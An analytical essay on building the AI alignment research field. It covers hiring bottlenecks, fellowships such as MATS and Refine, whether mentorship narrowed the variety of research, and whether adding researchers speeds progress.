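Impressions of this sort can also exaggerate the surplus, because the same people apply to several employers. Suppose 100 capable people want jobs, ten organizations have five places each, and everyone applies everywhere. Each organization gets 20 good applicants per place, but the field as a whole has only two. Hobbhahn does not say whether the estimate allows for this. One reader asked why some of the advertised salaries were so high if good applicants were so plentiful. Employers may have been competing for experienced people, who were scarce.

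In a passage labeled speculative, Hobbhahn also argued for rapid growth based on the size of the task. The Manhattan Project involved about 130,000 people and the Apollo program about 400,000, compared with perhaps 100 to 500 working full-time on alignment in 2023. If alignment was as hard as those projects, the field had to grow about a thousandfold. Doing that in 15 years, in time for transformative AI around 2040, would require tenfold growth every five years, or 58% a year. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and preferred tenfold growth every two years, or more than tripling every year. A handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. The comparison with the two projects is weak because most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran industrial plants, and alignment research may not have an equivalent use for so many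 workers.

Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer a "starter package" to groups of up to five people for about a year. At Hobbhahn's price per person, a group of five would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. If the research went badly, the group could disband.

### Objections to founding more organizations

One objection was that the field had few organizations because it had few good research agendas and few people able to lead them. Hobbhahn answered that people can learn to lead research, and claimed to know many who could already run an agenda for three to ten people. A new group could also spend its first year replicating published work, extending somebody else's agenda or taking on projects that other organizations wanted to hand over. This seems a reasonable plan that would teach the group a lot, but the group would still depend on the few people who set agendas until it had one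 of its own, and Hobbhahn gave no evidence of how often new groups develop one. Cotra commented that, in Open Philanthropy's experience, new organizations often ran into complications that academic and career-transition grants did not, particularly if the founders were young and inexperienced, so it set a higher bar for new organizations.

Others doubted that new organizations could find people to handle operations, such as finance, hiring and office management. Hobbhahn shared this worry before starting Apollo but dropped it after finding many good candidates and plenty of outside help. Some established nonprofits will host a new group and manage its money. However, a later review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), put operations among the hardest roles to fill, especially at senior level. Hobbhahn could still be right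 about a group of five, which needs little administration. A group that grows to fifty needs an experienced head of operations, and research programs were not training people for that job.

New organizations could also do harm by turning to capabilities research. OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the main developers of advanced AI. Hobbhahn replied that an organization with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. But organizations that couldn't train such models could still do harm in other ways, and Hobbhahn conceded that research on testing or interpreting models can also help capabilities. Leaders' records are not a complete safeguard either, since OpenAI's founders also said they cared about safety. One reader thought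 that having more independent organizations was itself a risk, because dangerous information could leak from more places and groups would have more conflicts. This reader preferred new groups inside existing organizations, but those organizations would then have needed more managers.

Some people thought that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and get jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify these researchers in advance and that they achieve more with a team around them. Hobbhahn also argued that if a small share of people produce most of the results, the same should hold in a field of 500 or 10,000, so this is no reason to stop at the current size. The point about identifying people is persuasive because, as Żurek notes, even the best hiring tests predict performance only moderately well. The point about field size is less persuasive because,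 if employers have any skill at choosing, the next hundred people they hire will on average contribute less than the last hundred and need at least as much supervision.

In all these replies, Hobbhahn assumed that a failed organization does little harm to the field. Hobbhahn argued that even if more than half of the organizations failed, many of their employees would otherwise have been unable to contribute, and they would leave with useful skills. Hobbhahn accounted for the employees' time but not for that of the people who would have to evaluate, advise and mentor them. Cotra was already too busy to accept open applications, and a wave of proposals from inexperienced founders would have needed particularly careful evaluation.

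### Research on individual grants

People who could not find a job could apply for a grant to do research alone. Hobbhahn called this a "band-aid". People with families or established careers were rarely willing to live on temporary grants, and Hobbhahn's anecdotal impression was that women were less willing than men. Many people also work better with colleagues. A grant pays for a researcher's time but doesn't provide a manager, and absorption capacity requires both.

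One of Hobbhahn's readers had led a team in a previous job and spent about $10,000 a week on training machine-learning models. They then did independent alignment research full-time for a year and a half, with help from a small grant. Many organizations turned them down for jobs, and they were considering part-time work in ordinary machine learning just to be on a team again. They also wanted to start an organization and had enough ideas to occupy several employees. They later added that *There should be more AI safety orgs* had connected them with a good position. Their case supports Hobbhahn's claim that employers were overlooking capable people, but it also suggests that some of those people needed an introduction more than a new organization.

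These grants were hard to get too. They often came from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers had limited money after FTX collapsed. One manager replied to Hobbhahn that even if the fund doubled its fundraising, it would probably support more independent researchers before it supported most new organizations. Another reader waited about ten weeks for a rejection without feedback. The fund told a third, after a similar wait, that it was too overwhelmed to give specific feedback.

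### MATS's reply

In its May 2023 reply to critics, MATS expected the shortage of jobs to ease. Three alumni had already started teams or organizations that hired other people: Hebbar's team at MIRI, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. MATS also expected growing interest in AI to bring in new employers and funders, and wanted capable people to be ready to join them early. It counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills that could get them an alignment job later.

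Alumni of MATS who found organizations could in principle create enough jobs for the other alumni. About 10% of alumni from before 2025 went on to found AI safety organizations, according to MATS figures that Żurek quotes. If each founder had a separate organization, each organization would have to employ nine other alumni to absorb the rest, or eighteen if founders worked in pairs. Organizations often reach that size, but a new one may take years to do so and may prefer to hire people with more experience.

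MATS was right to expect the field to grow. In a favorable account of this growth, *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* describes roughly 2016 to 2021 as a period when people built up skills and connections. It calls the period from 2022 one of "talent conversion", when AI attracted broader attention and the opportunities to be useful became clearer. If so, it made sense to train people before there were jobs for them, because organizations could not have trained them quickly once the opportunities came. But the people who benefited most had started before 2022, when there was much less competition, so their success is weak evidence about the larger groups that followed.

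Counting a move to academia as a success is reasonable if the person works on alignment there. Another of Hobbhahn's readers pointed out that universities produced most AI publications and that research groups at MIT, Berkeley, New York University and Cambridge already worked on safety. A university can pay and supervise a doctoral student without using the field's own money or managers. A move to industry is harder to judge, because someone gaining skills there for an alignment job might never take one, and might do capabilities research in the meantime.

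### What employers said in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs MATS, and wrote a report on the findings. Teichman concluded that technical organizations were short of senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire. If an organization took on juniors too quickly, supervision would get worse. Employers therefore wanted people who needed very little supervision, and most of those already had experience.

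This caution also led employers to rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and less on credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were not much use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An alignment researcher who had supervised many newcomers could say how a candidate compared with the others. Fellowships therefore became important for hiring as well as training, and people who missed out on one also missed the chance to earn a reference employers trusted.

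Some employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Teichman suggested that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as judgment, speed and independence, so that employers could compare candidates more easily.

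Some large organizations had room to grow but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers, rather than a lack of supervisors. AI companies also separated research from the work of putting safety methods into their products, and usually gave the product work to engineers they already employed. This work required years of software experience and knowledge of the company's systems, which an outside fellowship couldn't provide.

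AI tools were raising the standard further. Interviewees told MATS Research that experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than beginners did. Experienced engineers noticed when an AI system had written badly designed code and told it what to fix. Beginners more often accepted the code, and someone later had to rewrite it. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected people who could choose good research directions and check AI-generated work to become more valuable.

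This had not yet eliminated junior jobs. In late 2025 technical organizations still mostly wanted what MATS Research calls "iterators", people who can run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Teichman later commented that AI companies still wanted iterators but expected AI to take over most of their skills within a few years. If that happens, the field will lose some of the jobs in which juniors learn the judgment that employers want from senior staff. The shortage of supervisors could then get worse even as AI does more of the research.

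The interviews are evidence of what employers were thinking, but they do not show how common each problem was. Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and based it on fewer interviews in governance than in technical work. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it stood to benefit from the finding that fellowships matter for hiring. When a reader asked whether the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had come true, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked.

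### How the shortage had changed by 2026

Junior researchers still faced the shortage that critics had complained about in 2022, and there were many more of them. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Even if 2,500 people already worked in the field, it would have had to nearly double in a year to employ all the fellows. Fewer were actually looking for work, since some were students, already had jobs or attended more than one fellowship. Still, employers could hardly have grown fast enough to hire everyone who wanted to stay.

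Fellowships had also become very selective. According to Żurek, many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and many left places unfilled. This suggests that selectors rejected people because of high standards as well as limited places. Żurek thought fellowships were probably losing good people, partly because reviewers with thousands of applications had little time for each one.

Employers meanwhile had vacancies they could not fill, often for work that training programs were not designed to teach. By one count in 2025, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people who did not want to be researchers. The following spring, organizers of such programs counted about seven, with roughly 300 places a year. They reported that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who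 met the basic requirements. They were launching a program for non-researchers, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap, but Żurek heard similar accounts. Organizations wanted experienced managers who also understood AI safety, but they mostly found committed juniors or experienced people who knew little about the field.

Many experienced people were trying to enter the field. Eighteen of them, interviewed in 2026, averaged about 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer received 670 applications for a single position, and another found that some candidates with impressive careers performed surprisingly badly in work trials. Several interviewees said that employers would rather leave a position empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

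In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the web designer Marais (2026) described six months of trying to enter the field. Career advisers said the field needed people with Marais's skills and recommended volunteering. Marais redesigned one AI safety group's events page and another's entire website without pay, took courses and went to a conference, but had no paid contract by June. One reader doubted that the field could be desperate for such people if they had to work unpaid for months to get a job. Another, also trying to enter the field, wondered whether the system was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty rather than those with the most to contribute. Ben West, who was trying to hire people for such roles, doubted the common advice to write publicly and thought applicants should show they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted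 to do. But West also found it hard to advertise for very capable people without putting some of them off, and said that relying on referrals meant never hiring anyone outside a familiar circle.

These accounts come mostly from people still looking for work and from organizations trying to hire, so they cannot show how many capable applicants employers missed. They still make a general shortage of jobs an unlikely explanation for the whole problem, because employers had too few places for juniors, too few suitable candidates for senior roles, and no reliable way to assess experienced people whom nobody in the field knew.

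Money was less of a constraint than just after FTX's collapse, but funders still had trouble distributing it. Żurek reported that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants, which totaled hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplied well over half of the philanthropic money. Its technical AI safety team had tripled within a year, but its staff said they still lacked time to consider some promising opportunities. Żurek expected more money if Anthropic went public. The field would then need more grant evaluators, who often come from the same small group of experienced staff also able to supervise newcomers or run organizations.

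## Whether mentorship narrowed the range of research

The few senior researchers who could supervise newcomers also wrote their references and advised funders about them. This could give those researchers a lot of influence over which ideas newcomers worked on. Adam Shimi set out this worry in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (July 2022), which explained the thinking behind Refine.

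### Shimi's argument for variety

Shimi thought none of the existing approaches to alignment looked like a full solution. He expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", which fail but leave something to build on. He doubted they would be enough, especially if very powerful AI was only a few years away.

Shimi then argued from the history of science that when a problem is so unclear that people disagree about what would count as evidence, the answer usually comes from many people attacking it in different ways rather than from a lone genius. Each attempt reveals a little, and somebody may combine the pieces at the end. He pointed readers to the philosopher Hasok Chang's studies of early work on electrolysis and atoms.

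If Shimi was right on both points, the field needed more researchers who thought differently from one another. Twenty more people on one agenda might finish it sooner, but they would not help much if the agenda was missing something important. Shimi looked mainly to conceptual researchers for variety, because they decide how to formulate the problem. In the forum discussion of Conjecture's post, he observed that more and more people were working on alignment but the vast majority of newcomers ran experiments.

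Almost every program for training conceptual researchers relied on established researchers as mentors. Shimi thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of. As a hypothetical example, one mentor might picture a dangerous AI as an agent with a fixed goal, and that mentor's students would look for ways to specify or detect the goal. Another might picture a system that does whatever its training rewarded, and those students would try to improve the rewards. Both groups could do careful work for years without asking whether their picture was right. Shimi believed this early influence made it hard to explore a very different approach later.

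He described SERI MATS as an "accelerated PhD" that produced more researchers for established agendas. He said the same of the latest AI Safety Camp, which he had helped with, and thought the introductory reading course strongly reflected Richard Ngo's view of the problem. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other fields, aimed for variety, but its main purpose was not to produce new alignment researchers.

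Newcomers who avoided mentors had trouble getting feedback. Beginners received almost none on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, so they had to ask established researchers, whom they usually didn't know. Many people also believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that conceptual work required knowing all the earlier literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, or having a background in machine learning. These beliefs could reduce the variety of research, because someone who held them would spend longer absorbing the field's ideas before trying out their own.

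### Recruiting, choice of mentors and deference

Shimi focused mainly on what newcomers pick up from mentors, but programs can produce similar researchers for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Recruiting can narrow the range of research before mentorship begins, because a program that advertises in a single community gets people who have already read the same blog posts. In 2023, MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on two job boards run by organizations in the field, and on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. MATS cited this in its own defense, arguing that such people were more likely to want to reduce catastrophic risk than to advance capabilities. But excluding people who might do capabilities research can also exclude people with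 unfamiliar ideas. MATS advertised more widely for the summer of 2023, including on a popular YouTube channel, but by May it had not seen a large influx from the new sources.

The choice of mentors also affects the range of research. If every MATS fellow in the summer of 2022 worked within the agenda of one of the seven mentors, the cohort covered about seven agendas, however independently the fellows thought. A program can add variety by choosing mentors who disagree with each other, but it can't find a mentor for an approach that nobody has developed yet.

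The third is deference, which is hard to observe because a newcomer who has checked a mentor's reasoning and agrees with it will often do the same work as one who has just accepted it. A program can ask newcomers to explain why their project matters, but some can repeat the mentor's explanation without having checked it.

### How Refine tried to avoid the problem

Shimi modeled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. The program looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. Before it began, participants read posts by five researchers with different views of the problem. Shimi planned to spend the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can learn anything reliable about alignment.

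Participants were then to spend ten weeks repeating a cycle. A participant would propose an idea and discuss with Shimi its assumptions, most interesting parts and failings. If the discussion raised promising questions, the participant would pursue those next. If the two saw no good way to continue, the participant would write up what they had learned and start on something else.

Shimi acted as a "generalist mentor", someone who could see value and problems in almost any approach without recruiting people to an agenda. This also saved established conceptual researchers time. Five of them, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the participants' work at the end.

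Four of the five participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

### What happened to the five participants

Refine's goal was to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In November 2022, a few weeks after the program ended, Conjecture reported what the participants were doing:

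| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---:|
| Pursuing their own research, but not radically different from established approaches | 2 |
| Still developing a research direction | 1 |
| Found a neglected opportunity in field-building | 1 |
| Wanted more training before working directly on alignment | 1 |

Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 and said the trial had failed by its original measure. All five participants, however, said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several established researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although others gave negative feedback and some participants had already been working in the field.

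Shimi blamed recruiting first. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community centered on LessWrong. The applicants were alike in many ways, so he saw no chance that this would have brought in a linguist or a sociologist. Every training program he knew of had the same weakness, and even PIBBSS had trouble attracting social scientists.

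He also thought he should have selected more strictly. To start independent conceptual work immediately, a person needed to want to do it as soon as possible, tolerate the emotional and financial strain, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these criteria, but each fell short on at least one.

Finally, he faulted the teaching. Participants had mostly discussed two of Shimi's own frameworks and received feedback on their ideas. He now thought they should have begun with a broad overview of existing research, exercises in planning how their work would help, and a serious attempt to find holes in current models of alignment. If they had understood the problem better, they would have needed less help making their ideas relevant to it.

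Shimi's account of the teaching suggests another difficulty with his original plan. A generalist mentor also has assumptions about the problem, and Shimi was the only mentor, so nobody else's assumptions could offset his. Refine may have replaced the influence of several specialists with that of one generalist.

### Why Refine cannot settle the argument

Five people are too few to show whether this kind of program works. If each participant has a probability *p* of developing a radically different agenda, and their results are independent, the chance that none of the five succeeds is (1 − *p*)⁵:

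| True success rate | Chance of 0 out of 5 |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 77% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

Even a program with an excellent success rate of one person in five would therefore score zero a third of the time. Shimi's standard was also very high. He wanted more people like Wentworth, Hubinger and Paul Christiano, and named only five such researchers as examples. Even if there were 15 in a technical field of about 300 people, that would be 5%, and a program with the same rate would score zero about three times in four.

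Refine also had no comparison group. One reader asked for similar figures from MATS, and Shimi did not know of any. If MATS had also produced no radically different agendas among its first few dozen fellows, we could learn little about mentoring from Refine's result. Refine drew on the same community as other programs, so it couldn't show what would happen if a program recruited elsewhere.

A few weeks is also a short time to judge a research career. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, later helped organize ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. In 2024 Wentworth singled it out as a gathering of people making progress on the hard parts of the problem. ILIAD doesn't meet Refine's original goal, but Refine probably did more for variety than the score of zero suggests.

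Shimi lost confidence in the goal as well as the method. He came to think that training people to find new directions left the hardest question, how to solve alignment, to the next generation, and he preferred to work on his own ideas about it. He also thought MATS was taking over much of Refine's purpose. He had shared some of his material on the history of science with the MATS organizers and believed they would use it in a future program. He thought they were also trying to give scholars a broader view of the field. The main thing he did not expect MATS to provide was outreach to very different kinds of people.

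AFFINE has since tried something similar with an intensive retreat on "frame-finding" and the fundamental difficulties of alignment, where participants did much of the teaching.

### Deference at ML Winter Camp

The anonymous critics of Redwood Research gave an extreme example of the pressure to defer. At ML Winter Camp, held in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23, a speaker reportedly said that Christiano was the only person with a good research agenda and that he sent all his ideas to Redwood. The speaker reportedly told participants that the best thing they could do was aim for a job there. Working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano ran, would be even better, the speaker added, but they weren't smart enough for it.

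The critics did not name the speaker or say how they knew of the talk, so this is anonymous testimony about one event. If the account is accurate, some newcomers were under pressure to defer on their choice of career as well as their research. Someone who believed the speaker would have thought only one agenda was worth considering and only two organizations were worth joining, and so would have had no reason to compare agendas.

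This talk reminded the critics of how people had spoken about MIRI between about 2015 and 2017. MIRI had published little that outsiders could assess, so people who recommended it were mostly trusting its staff. MIRI later said that its research directions of the time had failed. The main danger of deference is that one person's mistake can spread to everyone who trusts them. The critics also reported that about ten people had felt pressure to conform or defer at Constellation, the shared office Redwood ran.

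Some deference is unavoidable, however, because a beginner cannot check every assumption in a field before starting a project, and a mentor's judgment is often better than theirs. Employers also mostly wanted people who could run experiments within an existing agenda. Deference does the most damage when people who are expected to set research directions have never examined the assumptions behind current work.

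### What MATS did about deference

MATS replied to critics in 2023 partly by pointing out that it selected mentors with different agendas and backgrounds. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other. It told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without assuming that the mentor is right.

Scholars with the same mentor usually shared an office, so MATS tried to separate them in housing and in the discussion groups for a more advanced reading course. Several scholars changed mentors during the program when their interests diverged.

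A month after arriving in Berkeley, each scholar had to submit a research plan with planned results and deadlines. The plan had to describe a threat model, which is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and explain how the project would help prevent it. A scholar who had taken on a project only because a mentor suggested it would at least have to work out the reasons for it. But the scholar could still borrow the mentor's threat model, and a mentor who had a say in whether the scholar continued in the program might not welcome a plan that rejected it.

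These measures seem sensible, but MATS gave no evidence of how well they worked. It could have asked scholars to describe their views of the problem before and after the program, then checked whether the views of those with the same mentor had become more alike. The number of scholars who switched mentors is weak evidence of independent thinking by itself, because a scholar can defer to the new mentor too.

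The measures also left recruiting mostly unchanged. Mixed discussion groups are less useful if everyone in them learned the subject from the same websites.

### Leventov's case for fewer approaches

In an April 2023 open letter to MATS's organizers, Roman Leventov, a software engineer with ten years' experience, agreed with part of Shimi's criticism but rejected his conclusion. Leventov thought that independent alignment researchers had to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science because the field had no settled theories or methods and its subject involved ethics as well as engineering. In his view, AI companies could partly compensate by running many experiments, but independent researchers usually couldn't.

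At a university, students pick up good scientific thinking from their supervisors over several years. Leventov doubted that this worked well even there, since it depends on the supervisor, and thought it would work worse in a months-long program. Leventov therefore argued that MATS should teach the philosophy of science directly. Only two of the previous cohort's seminars came close to doing this, in Leventov's view: a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

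But Leventov quoted Shimi's call for far more approaches and disagreed, arguing that with limited resources and little time, the best number of conceptual approaches was probably five to seven, or even fewer. Leventov expected developers to use several approaches together, and thought that more than three or four sound ones would cover almost all the complexity of human values. Leventov therefore preferred improving approaches that already had supporters, because developers were more likely to use them, but wanted as much originality as possible in related areas such as governance and information security.

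The disagreement depends largely on whether different approaches fail in the same places. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach misses 40% of what matters. Four approaches together would miss less than 3% if their gaps were independent (0.4⁴ is about 0.026), but still 40% if they all had the same gap. Shared assumptions would make shared gaps more likely, so Leventov's small number of approaches would be much safer if the people behind them had not all learned the problem from one another.

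Ryan Kidd replied that MATS did not aim to maximize originality. MATS thought good original research required broad knowledge of several disciplines, deep technical knowledge and careful thinking about the problem. The previous cohort had attended workshops on research strategy, and MATS planned more, including some on originality. MATS wanted a portfolio of research agendas that could succeed under different conditions.

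Kidd's personal view was closer to Shimi's. Kidd saw some chance that the field needed radically new ways to align AI, and worried that a system aligned by current methods might lose out to a more capable unaligned one. Leventov put the chance that this concern was right at about 10%. Kidd also disagreed with Leventov's suggestion to invite the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark, worrying that this might encourage scholars to think of AI as too much like a human mind.

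One reader thought Leventov had written to the wrong people, because MATS probably left research philosophy to its mentors. Kidd confirmed that mentors had the final say on which projects to offer and how to supervise them, and that the general seminars were optional. Mentors therefore largely decided which assumptions scholars worked under, even though MATS could teach scholars to question them.

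### Wentworth's explanation

In December 2024, John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* claimed that most of the field was "streetlighting", meaning that most researchers worked on easy problems rather than the ones that had to be solved for humanity to survive. He took this claim as his starting point and linked to other posts for the arguments.

His explanation does not require anyone to defer to a mentor. He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or a similar program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could mislead people. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders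 keep paying him. As this happens many times, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem was the more important one.

Wentworth also thought that newcomers instinctively avoided problems they couldn't see how to start on, and justified the choice afterward. He blamed this mainly on recruiting through effective altruism student groups, which attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought people generally needed about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist to make progress on the hard problems, and he wanted to recruit physicists and keep them mostly separate from the existing field. Shimi had also seen a problem with recruiting, but regretted the lack of linguists and sociologists.

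MATS disputed Wentworth's account of its recruiting. It replied that only about 20% of scholars in its last four or so programs had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups were its sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures count against that account, but a program whose top source of applicants is personal recommendations still recruits largely through people it already knows.

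The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed that much of the work was streetlighting but thought Wentworth was comparing the field with an ideal. Gao argued that most work in many fields is poor, and a few people make progress anyway. He pointed out that experts had once dismissed neural networks as a superficial imitation of language understanding, and that important early papers on large language models had received little attention. Wentworth answered that the poor work in alignment was also the most popular. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

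Another critic said researchers could also waste years by sticking to a hard problem that turned out to be irrelevant. Theorists disagreed about which problems were the hard ones, so most of them had to be wrong about something. In a later review, the critic argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a reasonable choice of solvable problems.

A doctoral student in physics asked in the discussion how to get started and received conflicting advice. One person told the student to think about the problem from scratch and study the existing field as if observing aliens. Another recommended MATS, because even a useless project would let the student meet people with different views and then choose something better. A third objected that MATS would use up the student's energy and create pressure to do easy research during and after the program.

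Another reply defended MATS's mentors but agreed that scholars should not have to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers. It suggested funding some of them to explore for one or two years. MATS's Residency now offers something similar. If Wentworth is right about incentives, such funding could increase the variety of research more than telling scholars not to defer, because people like Alice would have longer to find a way into a hard problem.

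### How varied the field is now

A 2023 survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, welcomed "whole new types of people", including PIBBSS fellows, philosophers and researchers who used a mathematical theory of learning. It also noted that the large AI companies were betting heavily on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

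The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists dozens of agendas but shows that researchers are spread very unevenly among them. It estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behavior by training it on its outputs, while 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) also sorts agendas by the problem they might address, with 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and only six for corrigibility, the problem of making an AI system accept shutdown or correction.

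These figures are rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. It mostly covered public work that researchers could already write papers about, so it probably missed some of the strangest early ideas. The 500 people are mainly company staff who train commercial models. A separate 2025 count must have left out many of these staff, because it found only about 600 people in the whole technical field. Companies would have hired people for this work whatever training programs taught, so the concentration is weak evidence that mentorship narrowed the field.

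In June 2026, *PSA*, a short post by two people working in AI safety, argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The exceptions it listed included ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. Much of the rest of the field tested models for dangerous abilities, worked on policy, or studied how current systems go wrong. The two later called the post's original title needlessly provocative and acknowledged that much of this other work also aimed indirectly at safe superintelligence.

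Readers named several groups that the list had left out, including MIRI. An ARC researcher estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, counting those who tried to align current systems with methods likely to remain useful. But the researcher agreed that far more effort had gone into gradual improvements than into methods that would work for AI of any ability, and thought people still undervalued foundational research.

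*PSA* counted people working on one problem, which does not measure variety. A field could have many different agendas and still neglect superintelligence. One reader also offered an explanation unrelated to mentors. Many people once expected that building human-level AI would require a theory of intelligence, which might also explain how to control it. Companies instead made rapid progress with large models and a lot of trial and error, so it became harder to see where theory would fit in.

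The mix of mentors at MATS has changed in the same direction. By one person's estimate, a third to a half of the projects in winter 2023–24 were in mechanistic interpretability, though MATS later moved away from that concentration. In late 2025, another commenter counted five mentors in its "agency" track but thought only two studied what agency fundamentally is. An earlier, smaller cohort had about six mentors working on such questions. A MATS staff member confirmed that the program had moved from theoretical toward experimental mentors and agendas, but said it considered the diversity of research when choosing mentors.

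MATS had also stopped requiring some scholars to take an introductory safety course. Someone who attended in the summers of 2023 and 2025 had to take one only the first time. The change could increase variety, because fewer scholars arrive with the same picture of the problem, but it could also increase deference to mentors, because scholars who have never studied the arguments have little basis for disagreeing. Mentors still choose their own scholars, and one tried selecting people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce results.

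## Whether more researchers meant faster progress

Supporters of growth expected a larger field to solve alignment sooner. Extra researchers speed up a field only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A second factory can add to output by making the same goods as the first, but two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

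### Soares's claim that researchers do not "stack"

In early 2023, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, argued that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He thought that anyone with enough vision and drive to lead research tended to start a new research direction instead of joining an existing one. He named five such people: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. In his view, none of them sped up the others much.

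He thought a leading researcher might work about twice as fast with one or two like-minded colleagues and good operational support. But he had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, and all had failed.

Soares didn't consider this anybody's fault. There were many possible approaches, few people had an intuition worth following, and those who did rarely had the same one. He thought fields often began this way, but he worried about time. If every leading researcher's approach took exactly 30 years of study to succeed, the first person to start would finish first, and later arrivals would not bring the solution forward. Soares called this a crude model and accepted that real approaches differ in length, so new people should shorten the expected wait at least a little.

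In a 2022 discussion of the field's prospects, another commenter had described newcomers almost the opposite way. Research groups were multiplying, but the commenter saw basically no new agendas and thought nearly all the existing ones were more than five years old. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Soares was writing about a handful of exceptional people and the commenter about everyone else. If so, training mostly helpers would speed up existing agendas by a limited amount, while training research leads would add new agendas without speeding up the old ones.

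### Work that has to happen in sequence

In *A note about differential technological development* (July 2022), Soares had explained why time mattered so much. Researchers can divide up the work of studying how an AI system behaves, because each can examine something different, but they can't easily divide up the work of finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Soares compared this second task to Einstein's work on general relativity, which he thought required somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone can see how to replace them. If alignment needed three rounds of that, five years would not be enough, however many people joined. One reader replied that Einstein had benefited greatly from working with mathematicians, so even this kind of work may go faster with the right colleagues.

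Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors, gives a rough idea of the effect. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* people divide up the rest, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

A project might take one person 20 years, with half of the work having to be done in sequence. Four people would still need 10 years for that half, but they could finish the other half in 2.5 years. They would take 12.5 years in total, which is 1.6 times as fast as one person. A hundred people would need 10.1 years, and no number of people could finish in less than 10.

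Soares gave an illustration with different numbers, in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on at the same time, and the other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. Forty suitable people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Ten people would need 100 years, so quadrupling their number to forty would cut the time to a quarter. Quadrupling it again to 160 would save no time, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

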